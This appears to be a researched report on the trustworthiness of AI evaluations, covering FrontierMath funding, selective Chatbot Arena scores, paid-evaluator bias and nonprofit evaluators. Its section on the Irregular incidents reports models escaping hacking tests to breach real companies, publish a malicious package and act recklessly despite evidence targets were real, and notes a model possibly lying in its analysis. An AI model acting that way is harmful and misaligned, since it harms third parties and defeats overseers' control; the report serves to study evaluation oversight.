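Sometimes the missing information is about the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of them private. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

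OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch first acknowledged this in a revision of its paper published the day OpenAI announced o3. Most readers learned of it only in January 2025, after someone pointed out on the forum LessWrong that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

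OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set to check. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems in its December 2024 test, and the model OpenAI tested then was not the one it released. The gap between the two scores therefore does not prove that OpenAI cheated, and no public evidence shows that it trained on FrontierMath.

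The December score would have persuaded fewer people if they had known that the company announcing it had paid for the exam and held most of the answers. Epoch's nonprofit status did not protect them, because the contract restricted what Epoch could disclose. A clause that makes an agreement's terms confidential could have the same effect on any evaluator that signs it, for-profit or not.

### Publishing the best of many scores

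A developer can also mislead with accurate results by running a test many times and publishing only the best score. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 its operators turned it into a company, LMArena, which now sells evaluations to developers.

A visitor to the Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

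*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI developer Cohere and several universities and institutes, examined about two million of these contests. The researchers also collected their own sample, asked unnamed models who had made them, and used the answers to attribute many private entries to particular developers. They concluded that the Arena let a small group of preferred developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they chose. They found that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most, and that Meta alone had tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4.

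In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score found by about 100 points. They also entered Cohere models in the real Arena, where two identical copies of one model received ratings 17 points apart, enough to put several other models between them. Cohere competes on the same leaderboard and so had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the statistical argument.

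Any score from a limited number of trials includes some luck. Suppose a developer obtains N independent scores for equally good versions, and the luck follows a normal distribution. The chance that one score falls below x, measured in standard deviations above the average, is Φ(x), and the chance that all N do is Φ(x)^N. For ten scores, the chance that all fall below x is one half when Φ(x) is about 0.933, or x is about 1.5. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, and its expected value is 1.54 standard deviations above average.

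The same selection can make a model look more resistant to red-teaming than it is. If 10% of attacks on a model truly succeed, the success rate measured in a test of 200 independent attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The right-hand column below shows the attack success rate a developer could expect to report if it ran the test N times and published the lowest figure.

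| Scores to choose from (N) | Expected best score, in standard deviations better than average | Lowest measured attack success rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | About 9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | About 8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | About 7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | About 6% |

LMArena rejected the accusation of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. LMArena also said that it had publicly explained private testing in 2024, and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody could use. It disputed the simulation as well, and pointed out that a released model continues to collect new votes, so the effect of early luck on its score should fade.

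The arithmetic partly supports LMArena. If each version received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its rating would have a standard deviation of about six points, and the best of ten equally good versions would gain about ten points by luck. A 100-point gain requires real differences in how much voters like the versions, with a spread of about 65 points. Choosing the best of those versions is ordinary product development, as long as the developer releases the one it chose.

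In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer.

Equal access to private testing also doesn't show readers how many results a developer chose from before publishing a score. A developer that pays for private tests can select results in the same way, and outsiders have no leaderboard to examine. The developer could correct for luck by retesting the chosen version on new cases, then publishing the second score and the number of versions it tried.

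### The Irregular incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' computers while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. Three other developers had similar incidents in Irregular's tests, and each decided for itself when to tell the public.

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the name Irregular had invented for the target company matched a real domain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published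 a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

Nobody noticed the intrusions for months. Neither Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had detected them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into the task, and that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design. It adds that developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read the logs.

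OpenAI had just disclosed that its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records for separate incidents. It went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
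| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; Google also hears at about this time |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account and names Irregular |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | The Information reports Meta's incident, and Meta confirms it |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January |
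| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reports Google's incidents, and Google confirms them |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident six days after Irregular's call. It said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment", but did not name those developers. Meta commented only after Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

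Google was the last developer to disclose. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in public repositories. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google did not tell the public at that point. Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

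Google had an argument for not publicising the incidents. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that they caused no damage, that Gemini stopped once it determined the systems were real, and that the behaviour was not misalignment. Google also made sure that the three companies, which were the most directly affected, knew about the incidents. It could reasonably regard the cause as a testing error that Irregular had already fixed.

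Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders should be cautious about this kind of conclusion. In July it, too, described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, after experiments on the transcripts, it withdrew that view and concluded that its models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. It also found that its first search had missed a fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Google may be right about Gemini, but it had not publicly identified the model when it confirmed the incidents, so nobody outside the company could repeat the analysis.

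Irregular's own account was late and incomplete. The firm wrote that it had waited to post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes, so a reader in August would have concluded that no other developer was involved. Google did not comment for another five weeks. Either Irregular's statement was wrong, or it did not count Google as a relevant customer, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that Google's incidents had the same cause.

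Irregular also described the disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario, and gave no total number of incidents. But Anthropic had already written that its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not make several incidents one incident, and that an outside reader had no way to disprove anything in Irregular's post. One of The Record's criticisms seems mistaken. It faults Irregular for not saying whether the victims had been told, but Irregular does state that it ensured they were.

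The UK AI Security Institute handled a comparable problem differently. On 28 July, its monitoring caught models from OpenAI and another developer acting outside the limits of a test. It told OpenAI on 3 August and had published a report by the next day. According to The Record, the institute named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and committed to an independent review. It may have acted differently because it doesn't rely on developers for its income, or because it found no resulting harm and so had less to admit, but one comparison can't separate these explanations.

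It is also unclear why Irregular waited. If it had signed terms like those OpenAI published, it would have needed written permission before revealing what a client's unreleased model had done. It also had a reason of its own to say little, because its error had contributed to the break-ins. Irregular was only partly to blame. Anthropic attributed the open connection partly to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests.

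In an August letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. If those obligations had included a deadline of 14 days after a developer learned of an incident, little would have changed for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, which all went public sooner. Google would have had to make its announcement about five weeks earlier.

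## Whether payment by the client biases findings

Wanting to keep its clients was only one of several possible reasons for Irregular to say little about their incidents. Most suspicions about paid testing are similarly hard to confirm, because if an evaluator softens a finding to please a developer, outsiders normally see only the softened version. The case that payment biases AI testing therefore relies mainly on reasoning about incentives and on evidence from other industries in which researchers could compare reports with the facts.

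### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The client chooses the evaluator.
2. The evaluator wants the client to hire it again.
3. A harsh report makes that less likely.
4. Outsiders would struggle to notice if the evaluator softened its report.

An evaluator can soften its findings without lying. It might give up early on an attack that was starting to work, rate a weakness as moderate when it could have justified "severe", or move an awkward result from the summary to an appendix.

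Developers choose their evaluators, except when a government institute tests a model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient whenever companies can shop around, and they compare AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency didn't give a bundle of mortgages the top rating, the bank could take it to another. Shopping around is harder when few firms can do the test, as with hacking tests, though a developer could still use its own staff.

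Commercial evaluators also want repeat work, because so few developers buy their services. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who take no fee feel some of the same pressure, because they still depend on developers for access.

It is much less certain that evaluators lose work because of harsh reports. OpenAI has kept working with Apollo Research since Apollo's unflattering report on o1. Google prepared to leave Scale AI because of Meta's stake in the company, not because of a bad score. These cases are only weak evidence against the idea, since a developer that let a contract lapse would have no reason to announce it, and a confidentiality clause could stop the evaluator from explaining what had happened. Fear of losing work can also affect an evaluator's report, even if the fear is mistaken.

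Softened findings are usually hard to detect. Thousands of people attack a popular model once it is public, so a claim that nobody can break it may be proved wrong within days. But a successful attack doesn't show that the evaluator found the weakness and played it down, because an honest team with a week of access could easily have missed it. A developer that receives transcripts of every attempt is better placed to notice softening, but it may also benefit from it.

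An evaluator can also please a client by testing less thoroughly. A quick, inexpensive test finds fewer problems, even if the report on it is accurate and leaves out nothing the evaluator found.

### When the client wants bad news

A developer that buys a private test usually wants the tester to find faults. If the tester misses one, criminals or journalists may find it after the launch, when it will cost more to fix. A red-teaming firm that never reported problems would look incompetent, and its client would soon hire another firm. Harsh reports therefore make repeat work more likely here, so the argument fails at its third premise. Gray Swan and Alice both advertise their skill at breaking models, which would make little sense if their clients were paying for reassurance.

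Client payment gives a red-teaming firm less reason to bias its findings when the developer wants to find faults than when it wants to reassure others with the result. A driver who takes a car to a mechanic because of a strange noise wants the mechanic to find the fault. At an official emissions test, the same driver wants a pass and may never return to a garage that refuses one. A developer can have both motives for a single test. Its engineers use the attack success rate to decide what to fix, and its communications staff then publish it in a system card for customers and regulators.

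A developer's reaction to a finding also depends on timing. A weakness that would have been useful to find three months before a launch is an obstacle three days before. Outside evaluators often get access only shortly before release, so much of their bad news arrives when it is least welcome. Within the developer, the safety team that ordered the test may be grateful for a serious finding while the managers responsible for the launch are not. The evaluator's prospects then depend on who awards the next contract.

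The result a developer wants depends on the test. It would like a low attack success rate, and a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge could spare it from adding extra safeguards. On a mathematics benchmark such as FrontierMath, it would like a high score. If payment biases findings, it should therefore make models look safer on some tests and more capable on others.

### When softening pays

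A simple condition helps to show what the incentive depends on. Suppose that an evaluator has found something its client would rather not publish. Let r be the added chance of losing the client if the evaluator reports the finding in full, and F the value of the future business it would lose. Let q be the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L the evaluator's loss if that happens. On average, full reporting costs the evaluator rF and softening costs it qL, so softening pays when:

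rF > qL

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator expects $5 million of future business from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. If the evaluator softened the report and was exposed, it would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost customers and reputation.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Expected cost of full reporting (rF) | Expected cost of softening (qL) | Does softening pay? |
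|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million | 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million | 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million | No |

The two costs are equal when q, the chance of exposure, is 0.05. An evaluator in this position would gain by softening its findings if it thought the chance was lower, and by reporting them in full if it thought the chance was higher.

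The condition also shows why a firm's number of clients matters. If the developer's future business were worth $20 million instead of $5 million, and nothing else changed, softening the findings would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%. But in a purely private test, a harsh report may help the evaluator keep the client, in which case r is negative and softening is never profitable.

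L is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on who would punish the evaluator. A firm that also sells to banks could lose many of those clients if they learned it had softened a report. A firm that worked only for developers might lose less, since a developer looking for reassurance might not mind a reputation for leniency. If a firm were exposed, people could also re-examine everything it had published, so L probably grows with each report the firm softens.

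The condition ignores that many evaluators would report honestly even at a loss, out of professional pride or because they took the job to make AI safer. It also treats softening as all or nothing, when an evaluator can choose how much to soften a finding. A slight change of emphasis may be enough to keep a client happy and almost impossible to prove, so the incentive favours small distortions over large ones.

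### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence that these incentives can affect real reports comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to both the factory and the regulator. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports.

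Few people trusted the audits. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Most of the factories in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and changed the rules for those factories in 2009 and 2010.

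| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

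Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They went to the factory unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers used the re-checks to set auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Towards the end of that year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories under the ordinary rules, so the researchers could see how honest those audits were.

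The auditors were not very honest. They reported that 7% of the ordinary factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but in the re-checks 59% did. Auditors also tended to report narrow passes, with 73% of their particulate readings falling between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. A narrow pass probably attracted less attention than a spotless result. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

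Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particulate readings were narrow passes, compared with 14% of re-checks at the same factories.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution readings at the factories the researchers had assigned to it than at those that had hired it. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from more honest firms volunteering for the new system. This may be the experiment's most useful finding for AI testing, because it suggests that an evaluator's good record under one arrangement is a poor guide to how it will behave under another.

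About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at those in the ordinary group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

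The experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. For the same factories, and nearly all at the same time, the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and how often anyone re-checked the readings. They say they had too few factories to test each change separately, and they also doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have won business. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, the fee would not have covered the cost of measuring anything. If they had raised the fee without re-checking the readings, auditors could have kept the money and invented the readings as before.

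There is some separate evidence about pay for accuracy, which began in the second year. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the researchers introduced this pay for all of those factories at once, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

The Gujarat experiment supports the conclusion that client choice, client payment, low fees and weak checking together produced many false reports, and that changing all four removed most of them. It does not prove that sending developers' fees through a neutral fund would alone make AI testing honest.

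Gujarat's factories also differed from frontier developers in that they bought audits because the law required it and had little to gain from an accurate one. They resemble a developer seeking reassurance more than one looking for faults. Pollution is also a physical quantity that a second team can measure a few days later, while an attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill and effort. But an AI evaluation can be easier to re-check than a factory audit. If the developer keeps a copy of the model and the evaluator keeps its transcripts, a second team can score the same attempts again and run new ones on the same model, whereas the weather and the state of the boilers may change between visits to a factory.

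### Bond ratings, emissions tests and drug trials

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, used to charge investors for their ratings. The two largest American agencies switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between these dates to compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds.

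When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, which in the version of the study published in 2012 meant bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality.

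Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the result. This makes it better evidence about the effect of payment alone than the Gujarat experiment, although S&P did not switch at random and may have changed its methods in other ways. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, which suggests that the higher ratings of the 1970s were more informative. Both findings could hold if, for example, issuers gave better information to the agencies they paid, and S&P's earlier ratings had been too harsh. Developers might likewise share more with an evaluator they have hired, so a paid test could be both more favourable and better informed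 than an unpaid one.

Changing who pays may introduce a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can favour those investors' own positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

Vehicle emissions tests provide evidence about how competition for customers can bias findings. In New York State, private garages carry out most of these tests, and the state fixes the price. Garages therefore can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient, since drivers want their cars to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return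 to the same station the following year, so a station risked losing customers by failing cars honestly.

About 93% of cars passed, and each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means each additional competitor led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Stations that served only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, had no customers to lose, and nearby competitors had no such effect on them. Competition also made little difference for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate.

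Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors to stations at random, but these comparisons make innocent explanations less likely. For instance, if busy neighbourhoods had better-maintained cars, the effect should also have appeared among newer cars. The researchers also found that stations in their first year responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

In vehicle emissions testing, more competition among inspectors helped car owners at the expense of everyone who breathed the exhaust. If the same is true of AI testing, more evaluators could make reports more lenient, and new firms without established clients would deserve the most scrutiny. AI evaluators compete on price and skill, which New York's emissions inspectors largely couldn't do because prices were fixed, so AI evaluators may rely less on leniency to win clients. But they also have far more discretion than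 a mechanic plugging a computer into a car, and in New York the effect appeared where inspectors had more room to manipulate the result.

Researchers have studied whether funding affects findings much more in drug trials than in AI testing. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

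The company-funded studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks were missing something. Companies may choose comparisons that their product is likely to win, or they may fund more promising products, in which case some of the difference is not bias.

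Company-funded studies were also only 0.83 times as likely as other studies to have conclusions that agreed with their results. This matters to readers of system cards because a developer or evaluator can run a careful test and still lean towards a favourable answer through the questions it chooses and the way it summarises the results. Checking the test for errors would not reveal either bias.

### Bias that evaluators don't notice

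The condition rF > qL describes an evaluator that weighs its options and decides to mislead. Most people who do biased work probably never decide to mislead anyone. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the more common process "moral seduction". Pressures to favour the client build up gradually, each concession looks reasonable, and professionals come to believe that outsiders who worry about their independence are ignorant or unfair. The paper's main examples are the American accounting firms whose clients collapsed in scandal in the early 2000s, including Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron.

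Moral seduction is a theory about how people in these firms behaved, but the scandals alone can't show which auditors deceived themselves and which lied. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of the theory by comparing participants' private judgements with their public statements. A link to an interested party biased both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgements matched the public ones, which suggests that participants believed what they said.

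An evaluator of AI models has to make many judgements that could be biased in this way. Suppose an agent does something harmful on one run in 50 and the evaluator suspects a fault in the test software. If the evaluator likes the client, it may look for a fault until it finds one, then drop the run. If the same agent behaves well on a run it should have failed, the evaluator may not think to check the software. It could make both choices without feeling dishonest. Deciding whether an answer gave "meaningful" help to an attacker, or when a team has tried hard enough, leaves similar room for bias.

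Unconscious bias limits what penalties can achieve. Raising q or L will deter an evaluator that is considering deceiving, but not one that sincerely believes its report. For the same reason, even a sincere assurance from an evaluator that payment doesn't affect its work is weak evidence. More useful remedies take the judgement away from anyone with a stake in it, for example by having a second person score the transcripts without knowing which developer made the model.

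The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can still greatly change what auditors report. The same firms reported very differently under the new rules, which would not have happened if their auditors had been too self-deceived to respond to incentives. But it is hard to invent pollution readings unconsciously, and AI evaluators' judgements usually leave more room for sincere error. Better incentives might therefore improve AI evaluation reports less than they improved pollution reports.

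An evaluator that the developer doesn't pay may still be biased against it because the evaluator and its donors believe that AI is dangerous.

### Direct evidence about AI evaluators

None of this evidence measures the size of the effect in AI testing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any alternative to client payment because they found little empirical evidence about the alternatives. They illustrate the dangers of client payment with an example from financial auditing, and Kalkar and colleagues use the credit-rating agencies. Neither group reports a measured difference between paid and unpaid evaluators of the same AI model.

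Outsiders can learn little about payment bias by comparing published reports. METR, which is unpaid, and Irregular, a business, both reported on GPT-5, but they mainly test different abilities. A difference in tone could come from the subject, the access OpenAI gave each organization or the individual writers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how developers choose among scores, which is a different problem from whether an evaluator softens its reports.

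To study this well, researchers would need to know which weaknesses a model really has. They could train models with planted flaws, such as an agent that obeys hidden instructions in calendar invitations but resists them elsewhere. They would then hire evaluators to test the models under four arrangements, in which either the developer or a lottery selects the evaluator and either the developer or a neutral fund pays. The fee, time, access and computing budget would be the same in every case. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this design could separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice.

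Each firm should work under all four arrangements, on different models and in random order, so that researchers could compare its findings across arrangements. The prospect of repeat work would also have to be real. Where the developer chooses the evaluator, it would need another contract to award after reading the reports, and the evaluators would need to know that.

The most important measurement would be the difference between what an evaluator found and what it reported. If a planted flaw doesn't appear in the evaluator's logs, the evaluator may have lacked skill or time, or may not have tried very hard. If the flaw is in the logs but the evaluator left it out of the report or described it as minor, it is more likely that the evaluator softened its findings. Readers who didn't know the payment arrangement could rate how serious each report made the flaw sound. Researchers would also need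 to compare how hard the firms looked, since a lenient evaluator might avoid finding the flaw at all.

Bias from client payment would be hard to measure because there are perhaps only a dozen capable firms. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of discovered flaws that firms report, a study would need roughly 80 flaws in each of the two groups compared, and more in practice because findings from the same firm tend to resemble one another. Each firm would therefore have to test many models, and the study could cost millions of dollars. It might still miss a smaller bias that mattered.

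A cheaper experiment could test individual judgement. Researchers would ask professional red-teamers to score the same set of borderline transcripts. They would tell a random half that the developer had commissioned the work and might hire them again, and tell the rest that a neutral body had commissioned it. Milder scores from the first half would show that the prospect of work from a developer can affect how people read identical evidence. The experiment would not measure pressure from a red-teamer's own managers or the effect of a long relationship with a client.

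Developers could send a random sample of completed tests to a second evaluator that had not seen the first report, pay it the same whatever it found, and publish how often the two evaluators disagreed. This would give outsiders a first estimate of how much a finding depends on who did the test, though it would not isolate the effect of payment, particularly if the developer also chose the second evaluator.

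## Nonprofit evaluators that refuse developer money

An evaluator can avoid the conflict of interest that comes with a client's fee by not charging one, as the nonprofit METR does. METR has also published many of its terms with developers, so outsiders can see what an evaluator gains by refusing developers' money and what it still needs from them.

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR pays for its work mainly with donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, and donations that others, such as a charitable fund, make at an employee's direction.

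METR used to be less strict about donations. In an earlier fundraising appeal for METR, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Many employees own shares in the developer they work for, so nearly half of METR's money could have come from people who stood to lose financially if it found something serious.

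METR's supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Why donate?* presents this wide range of donors as a safeguard for its independence. But METR doesn't list how much each donor gave, so readers can't check whether any donor provides more than the 10% or 15% of income at which financial auditors start to worry about a client.

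METR's funding has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, its share of the $38 million that the fundraising initiative had raised for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new commitments for the six months to August 2026, more than four times as much. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the $71 million is not METR's yearly budget.

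METR does accept large amounts of free tokens. It used roughly $400,000 of free credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is less than 1% of the funding commitments it had just announced, so METR could probably have paid for them.

OpenAI also gave METR help that an ordinary customer can't simply buy. It raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and it let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had been interfering with its work on hacking transcripts. METR calls this permission crucial, and an evaluator would need it even if it paid for every token.

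METR then relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Evaluators that depend on developers' models as research tools have this problem even if they pay for the tokens.

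### SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI

A nonprofit evaluator may still take developers' money. SecureBio asks developers to cover at most the cost of an assessment. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has no profit to lose, though its staff may still depend on the income.

Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) are also nonprofits, and both helped found the forum behind AEF-1. That standard bans only fees that depend on results, so a group can support it whether it refuses developers' money, limits it or charges the full price. Readers therefore need each assessment by either group to state who paid for it.

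### Apollo Research's case for charging

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their overseers, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) justifies this by arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries.

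A market price can also make favours easier to spot. If a developer paid three times the usual rate, the extra would look like a gift. If it paid nothing, people might ask what the evaluator hoped to get instead. But no prices for this kind of work are public, so outsiders don't know what fair market value is.

Apollo Research refuses pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome. It also takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not evaluate it. These rules are sensible, and the ban on separate grants removes an easy way to reward a friendly evaluator. But the published rules do not limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer.

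In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a legal home for projects without one. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

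Apollo raised its first investment round from the venture firm 50Y and others, and it set up a team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy will continue to support Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought the property at that price, so the investors did not get donor-funded work for free.

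Apollo's investors expect their shares to gain value, which gives the company more reason to keep its clients. Apollo also now has a product to sell, as Gray Swan does with its filter. An alarming evaluation of coding agents could help Apollo sell its software for monitoring them. If a developer bought that software, Apollo might later have to judge safeguards that included its own product. A separate product team reduces the day-to-day overlap, but the same shareholders profit from both the evaluations and the software.

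Apollo's main safeguard is reserving board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors hold one of the three current seats and would hold two of six if the board expanded. They would need other directors' votes to win an ordinary majority vote, although a public resignation could do a lot of damage to a company whose business depends on being trusted.

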